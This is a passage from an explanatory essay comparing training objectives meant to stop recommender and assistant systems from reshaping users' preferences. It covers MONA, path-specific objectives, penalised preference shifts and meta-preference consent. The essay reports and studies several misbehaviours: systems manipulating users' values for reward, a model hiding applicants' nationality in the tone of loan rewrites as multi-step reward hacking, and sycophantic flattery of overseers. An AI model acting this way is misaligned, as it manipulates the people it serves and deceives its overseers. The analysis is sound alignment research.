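*Endorsement afterwards.* Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging people towards better choices, proposed that a nudge should leave people better off as judged by themselves. The philosopher L. A. Paul objected to Sunstein that if a nudge changes people's values, they may approve of it only because of that change. Pettigrew (2022) discusses this objection in *Nudging for changing selves*.

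In a second version of Alice's case, Carroll and colleagues suppose that her assistant learns to maximise her future satisfaction. It finds that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly, free of guilt and truly satisfied. The change therefore passes the test, although it would have horrified her at the start.

*Endorsement beforehand.* This test would protect Alice, but it allows changes that people want and then hate, as in the earlier example of the man who longs to be a poet. It also blocks changes that people would rightly welcome later. For example, someone raised with a strong prejudice may be appalled at the thought of losing it.

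Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why advance judgement can be unreliable. Some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned in any other way, and also change what they care about. Paul's best-known example is having a first child. A person deciding whether to become a parent can't fully know what it will be like for them, and they may not have the same values when they find out. Paul suggests that they can still choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become. They can make that choice honestly, but it is very different from approving in advance of the values they will end up with.

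One approach judges a changed desire by how the change came about. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes people who work at acquiring a value they don't yet fully grasp. A student might take a music course because she suspects there is more in a symphony than she can hear. She can't yet give a music lover's reasons for listening, but each thing she learns guides the next step. Nora Ammann drew on this idea in a 2023 series of essays about AI and value change, which connects the legitimacy of a change with self-determination. On this view, a process is suspect if it weakens a person's ability to go on examining and revising their values.

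This test rules out the soothing assistant, which worked by making Alice less inclined to think about her health. But a good process doesn't guarantee a good result. Parfit's secret sadist might have arrived at that way of life through years of free and careful reflection.

Many welcome changes also involve little reflection. Pettigrew's article *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) mentions people who were fairly indifferent to raising a child and become devoted to the child after it arrives. It also cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of their new country. These parents and emigrants may not have tried to change, and we wouldn't usually call either change illegitimate.

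Combining the tests helps in some cases. Pettigrew's book describes Giang, who takes everything seriously and would like to value frivolity a little more. He is thinking of spending more time with a witty friend because he expects her outlook to influence his. He wants the change, he is bringing it about himself, and he can stop seeing her if he dislikes the result. If he is also glad afterwards, he passes all three tests.

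Requiring a changed desire to pass all three tests in every case would be too strict, since it would rule out the love of a parent who had never wanted children. But passing any one test should not be enough, because Alice's assistant passes the first. Requiring all three is easier to defend when somebody else causes the change. A parent's values will shift in ways nobody planned, whereas an assistant's designers can often choose not to have it talk Alice out of her worries.

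## Training objectives that limit influence on preferences

A company may decide that its assistant shouldn't talk people out of their values. But if engineers train the assistant to maximise a score, the decision has no effect unless they build it into the score or the rules for earning it. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this. Each protects people in some cases, but also either allows changes people would hate or blocks changes they would welcome.

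### Scoring by the preferences someone would have had

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse a recommender by drawing arrows from each part of the situation to whatever it affects. The posts affect the user's opinions, and posts and opinions both affect clicks, which are the reward. Because this creates a path from posts through opinions to the reward, the system may be able to gain by changing the opinions. They suggest cutting the last step of that path by rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. A separate model predicts which posts the user would have clicked on with their original opinions. The system still has to find posts the user would like, but it gains nothing by changing what the user likes.

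If engineers trained the separate model on data from people who had already read fifty recommended posts, its predictions would include the effect of those posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it instead to predict the clicks each post would get if it were offered individually.

A permanent record of someone's original opinions can lock them in, as initial reward does. The *natural-shifts* objective, one of eight that Carroll and colleagues compare, tries to avoid this. It scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then if the system had done nothing:

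sum over every step t and preference state θ of P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Suppose Bob already believes in conspiracy theories, but would go back to disliking them after one step of being left alone. Under the natural-shifts objective, showing him a conspiracy theory scores 100 on the first step and −100 on any later step. The best policy over ten steps is to show him one on the first step and then do nothing, for a total of 190.

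This objective doesn't help Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. If the system left him alone, he would keep his ambition, so the objective still favours turning him into a poet. It also doesn't reward helping people reach a view they wouldn't have reached by themselves. Diana, who is too tired to exercise, would stay tired without the system, so every nudge from her AI trainer scores −100.

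*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues, applies a similar idea to systems that might interfere with their own reward functions. They point out that such objectives are harder to specify and take more computation to optimise. A recommender poses a further difficulty, because nobody observes the preferences a user would have had without it.

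### Ignoring rewards that come through changed preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, cut the path at an earlier step. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might be an example. When the system evaluates an action, it assumes that the delicate part will develop as it would have after some default action:

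value of action a = expected reward if the system takes a, but the delicate part develops as it would after the default action

In one example, a robot is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but someone is blocking it, and the robot could push them into a river. An ordinary learner pushes them in and collects 10. If the person's position is treated as delicate and the default is that they stay put, the robot plans as if pushing them would not move them, so it takes the long way. But it still responds to where the person actually is, so it takes the short way if they fall into the river by accident.

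That flexibility can bring back lock-in, because the calculation restarts from the person's current preferences at every decision. If Bob comes to believe in conspiracy theories by accident, the next one scores 100, so the system shows it to him. This keeps him believing in them, so the system makes the same choice at the next decision. The natural-shifts objective avoids this if his natural preferences would have stayed the same, because it never updates its starting point to match his changed preferences.

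Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on simulated recommenders. The simulated users became more interested in the topics they saw, and the most successful recommenders periodically replaced the least successful. The researchers tried three defaults: random recommendations, a simple rule for how tastes usually drift, and tastes that stay fixed. All three slowed the change in users' tastes without noticeably reducing the accuracy of the recommendations.

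Users' tastes still changed, however. Good recommendations showed people more of what they already liked, which strengthened their tastes whether or not the system gained from it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part, here people's tastes, is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many sides. But they note that if the content that most interests someone would also radicalise them, a system could radicalise them just by serving their interests.

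This objective would also be hard to measure in a real product. Engineers would need to know how a user would respond to a series of recommendations if those recommendations had no effect on how the user's tastes developed. No experiment can produce such a user, so any estimate beyond a single step has to come from a simulation or further assumptions.

### Forbidding any departure

A stricter rule is to maximise real-time reward but allow only policies that leave the person's preferences to evolve as they would have anyway:

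P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

Carroll and colleagues call this *constrained real-time reward*. It rules out both deliberate influence and side effects, so it protects both Bob and Derek. But it also forbids Diana's nudge, and a tutor couldn't use it if lessons ever made pupils like a subject more. The probabilities have to match exactly, so a news app would break the rule by raising someone's chance of becoming interested in politics from 10% to 10.1%. In most of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only optimal choice.

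The rule also has a gap: it lets an app change individual users' preferences as long as the probabilities stay the same. Suppose each user has a 50% chance of coming to prefer sport and a 50% chance of coming to prefer music. An app that swapped the two outcomes would satisfy the rule, because both probabilities would still be 50%, but it would give every user the opposite taste from the one they would have had. An unriggable learning process, which fixes the expected result but not the result in each case, has the same weakness.

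### Planning one step ahead, with approval

A system that maximises only the next reward can't benefit from changing someone later, but it may still show them clickbait. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, add foresight without lengthening the horizon. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step the system maximises

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will improve things later. In the earlier clickbait example, a trusting user gives news a score of 5 and clickbait 7. If the overseer expects the lost trust to matter and gives clickbait an approval of −3, its total is 4 and the system shows news. An overseer could also approve of Diana's nudge while disapproving of Bob's conspiracy theories, although the two cases have the same scores. This is a real advantage, but it works by leaving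 the judgement about acceptable influence to the overseer.

The researchers designed MONA to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system takes several actions that together earn a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow did 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, and then used the tone to decide. With MONA it didn't, because the reward for rewriting an application didn't include any reward from the later decision.

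The paper proves that a MONA system has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to control the approval it gets now, for example by persuading the overseer that an action will turn out well. If the overseer is also the user, the system can still gain by flattering them. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't prevent sycophancy within a single reply. MONA also rules out good plans that the overseer can't recognise as good, so they advised against using it on the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones.

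### Penalising predicted shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to predict how a recommender will change people before anyone releases it. They start with records of what earlier recommenders offered and what users chose, and proceed in four steps:

1. They assume a formula for how preferences lead to choices. Like the Bradley–Terry model, it makes people more likely to choose items they value more.
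2. They train a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from their history. The network never sees true preferences, so they judge its estimates by how well the formula then predicts the user's next choice.
3. They let the new recommender make an offer to a simulated user, and use the estimated preferences to simulate a choice.
4. They add that choice to the user's history and repeat the process, which gives a forecast of how the user's preferences would develop.

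They then train the recommender to do well by three sets of preferences at once:

r(current preferences) + ν₁ × r(initial preferences) + ν₂ × r(preferences after random recommendations)

Here r measures how well the chosen item matches a given set of preferences, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. The researchers weight all three terms equally. Suppose one item scores 8 by the user's current preferences but only 2 and 3 by the other two sets, while another scores 6, 5 and 5. The second item has the higher total, 16 to 13, although the user would currently prefer the first.

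The test used simulated users whose true preferences were known. Users with certain tastes were designed to behave more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes. The table shows the total rewards when the recommenders trained directly on these users, with known preference dynamics. The long-horizon systems used reinforcement learning.

| Preferences used to score the recommendations | One step ahead, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | One step ahead, penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
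|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender earned the highest reward under users' current preferences because it had shifted many users to the same easily satisfied taste. Its reward under their initial preferences was slightly below zero. The penalty raised the reward under initial preferences to 6.21 and cut the reward under current preferences by about 30%.

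The penalty also worked when the recommender trained only on the forecasting model. Tested on the simulated users themselves, it scored 5.48 by current preferences and 5.61 by initial ones, compared with 6.40 and −1.24 without the penalty. However, the forecasts overestimated the score of the system that most needed checking, the unpenalised long-horizon recommender in the table. They put its score by initial preferences at 1.28, when the true figure was −0.08. A company that relied on such forecasts might underestimate how much its system was changing people.

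These results show that the penalty can work as intended, but the researchers chose how the simulated users behave and which shifts count as safe. Real preferences can't be observed directly, so in practice much would depend on the assumed choice formula. If people skipped songs out of boredom and the formula had no term for boredom, the network would record the skips as a change of taste.

### Why random recommendations?

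Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare each user with someone who could see all available content and freely choose how their tastes develop. No such person exists, so their comparison uses random recommendations, which at least don't favour any particular outcome for the user.

A random feed still influences preferences. If four-fifths of a catalogue is celebrity gossip, about four-fifths of a random feed will be too, and users may come to like gossip because the company stocks so much of it. In the simulation, the preferences of users with random feeds drifted in the opposite direction from those of users with trained recommenders. The difference between the two groups therefore includes the effect of the random feed as well as that of the trained recommender.

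If someone discovers jazz through an app and is glad of it, their tastes still differ from the tastes a random feed would have given them, so the penalty applies. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback and treat a large departure from the baseline as a reason for closer inspection, which is more defensible than treating every departure as harm.

### Giving every preference state a veto

Another approach allows influence if every version of the person would accept the result. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

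expected total of R_θ under π ≥ expected total of R_θ under π_noop, for every reachable θ

Carroll and colleagues' *ParetoUD* objective considers only policies that pass this test. From these, it selects one that can't be improved by the standards of one preference state without becoming worse by the standards of another.

Suppose a beginner scores each language lesson at 3 and having no lesson at 2, but would score them at 8 and 1 once fluent. Lessons pass the test although they change the person. But under Bob's natural preferences, inaction totals 100 over ten steps. Showing him a single conspiracy theory reduces that total to −100 + 9 × 10 = −10, so he vetoes it. Each further conspiracy theory lowers the total by another 110, so only inaction passes. Diana's numbers are the same, so she doesn't get her nudge either.

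The test becomes stricter as the number of reachable states grows, because each state adds a veto. A state counts as reachable if any policy could produce it, even one that nobody would use. If a terrible teaching method could make the language learner hate lessons, the version of the learner who hates them could veto good lessons too. Kanwal and Tran object that the test would probably lead to inaction in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that if only inaction passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

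### The eight objectives compared

Two of the eight objectives remain. *Final reward* scores every step by the preferences the person ends up with. *Privileged reward* uses one set of preferences that the designers consider correct, such as those the person would have without certain biases. The table shows what each objective would lead to over ten steps if Bob started out disliking conspiracy theories.

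| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Best policy for Bob | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Always show conspiracy theories | Rewards changing people into those who give higher scores |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Always show conspiracy theories | Ignores every earlier objection, so influence can pay within one step |
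| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Do nothing | Locks in early preferences, and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those expected if the system did nothing | Do nothing | Makes Derek a poet, and never nudges Diana |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at that step, with no influence allowed | Do nothing | Forbids teaching that changes a pupil's tastes |
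| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, for the next step only | Do nothing | Can favour clickbait, and can't plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to decide which preferences are correct |
| ParetoUD | All reachable ones, each with a veto | Do nothing | Often permits only inaction |

Five of the eight objectives avoid influencing Bob, but for the same reason they don't help Diana get off the sofa. To protect Bob and still help Diana, designers need information that the scores don't include, such as what each of them thinks about being changed.

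### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that counterfactual preferences, path-specific objectives and penalties all fail to account for the fact that people welcome some of the changes a recommender causes. One person may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, while another may dislike mushrooms but wish they liked them. A system with this information could avoid strengthening the first person's taste for such films and help the second person learn to like mushrooms.

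They propose *preference-change consent*. Before showing an item, the system would predict how the item might change the user and ask whether they mind. Film classification similarly warns people about a film's content before they watch it. The system could also tell users what preferences it has inferred. If it had wrongly inferred that a user was a fan of 1970s musicals, the user could correct it, and the system could then treat the behaviour that led to the inference as an anomaly.

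The correction is much easier to provide than the consent. To ask for informed consent, the system must accurately forecast its own effects, and the best evidence for such forecasts so far comes from simulations. Most influence also builds up over thousands of items. Few people would object to any one video, and nobody would answer a question before each one. A company could instead ask about a general direction, such as whether the user would mind becoming more interested in politics over the next few months.

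Ashton and Franklin admit that a system could also influence meta-preferences, and might then change a person with that person's apparent permission. They say that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. Kirk and colleagues offer some support for this, having found that people mostly stood by their general wishes for AI after 22 months, but nothing in that study was designed to change those wishes.

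If a system needs a person's permission to earn more reward, it has an incentive to obtain that permission. Over 100 steps, a system that maximises real-time reward gains 8,800 points by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If it first had to persuade him that open-minded people welcome such changes, and lost 1,000 points doing so, it would still gain 7,800. Recording his meta-preferences at the start and never updating them would remove this gain, but it could also hold him to views about himself that he had good reason to abandon. Designers therefore face the same choice between initial and current meta-preferences as they do with preferences.

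### Limits on the size and speed of change

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should improve people's well-being subject to five constraints on how it changes them:

- *Inner coherence*: it shouldn't create lasting conflict between someone's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: the person should approve of the whole course of events when looking back from the end.
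- *Bounded influence*: their preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where a baseline policy would have taken them.
- *Epistemic integrity*: the system shouldn't increase the factual errors on which their preferences depend.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: when it is unclear what they want, the system should keep their options open.

Epistemic integrity comes closest to distinguishing Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy theories change what Bob wants by giving him false beliefs, while the trainer's nudge changes what Diana wants by giving her more energy. Reflective endorsement is weaker by itself, because the assistant that soothed away Alice's worries could satisfy it.

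Bounded influence is the most precise of the five. Let Δₜ be the distance at time t between the person's expected preferences with the system and their expected preferences under the baseline. The constraint requires

Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B

Δₜ ≤ δ_max at every t

B is a total budget for influence. Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap at any one time. If δ_max is 0.1, a recommender could move someone the full 0.1 on the first day. A speed limit would restrict how much the gap can grow from one day to the next.

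Because the budget adds up Δ each day, a small, lasting change could use up more of it than a drastic one that soon wore off. If an app raises someone's interest in cooking by 0.1 on the first day and the interest lasts, Δ is 0.1 every day and the total reaches 36.5 after a year. The formula also compares averages, so it can miss large changes. If a feed were equally likely to push someone far to the left or far to the right, their expected position wouldn't move and Δ would be zero. Comparing the full range of outcomes would correct this.

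Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure preferences, where to set the limits on influence and which baseline to use. They suggest a human tutor might be the right comparison for educational software. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is a poor standard when someone is already addicted or subject to discrimination, since leaving that person's preferences alone could preserve the harm. They propose a framework but don't test it on people or in simulations.

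Kanwal and Tran call the five constraints meta-preferences, although the designers would write them. Ashton and Franklin use the term for users' own views about their preferences. A rule fixed by the designers would be harder for a system to influence than a user's answer to a question. But the constraints might also prevent the system from helping a user who wanted to change quickly, perhaps to overcome a phobia.

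### Collecting ratings after long use

A simpler remedy is to ask people what they think of a system after a month instead of after one reply. This directly addresses snapshot error. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, it would have shown how much the warm assistants' lead shrank over the month.

Such ratings take a long time to collect. If each one required twenty conversations of five minutes, collecting one for each of the 33,000 prompts behind InstructGPT would take 55,000 hours of conversation. Each rating would also cover hundreds of replies without showing which of them helped, and it might partly reflect whether the rater had a good or bad month at work. The model could be out of date by the time the results arrived.

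People who dislike a system also tend to leave before anyone asks them to rate it. Suppose 100 people start, 40 who would have rated it 3 drop out, and the remaining 60 rate it 8. The recorded average is 8, but it would have been 6 if everyone had answered. A company can reduce this error by paying people to answer even if they have stopped using the product.

The more serious problem is that by the time someone gives a late rating, the system has helped shape their preferences. Training on such ratings is close to optimising final reward, which gives the system an even stronger incentive to influence preferences than real-time reward does.

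Farquhar and colleagues found a related problem when they let approval in the loan experiment depend on outcomes. They passed each rewritten application to a separate, unchanging model and used its loan decision as feedback, instead of asking an overseer to judge the application. The system again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the text, even though it still planned only one step ahead. They therefore disagree with a proposal by Liang and others to reduce sycophancy by showing raters the simulated consequences of a reply. Seeing the consequences may help a rater notice that a pleasant answer was bad advice, but ratings based on them also reward the system for anything that makes the consequences look good.

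Late ratings are safer for checking a finished system than for training one. A company could randomly assign people to one of two versions for a month, then ask what they think of it and whether they wanted how it had changed them. It could compare their answers with what they had said beforehand and with the answers of a third group that had used neither. Always releasing the higher-rated version would still select for influence, but much more slowly than training on every rating.
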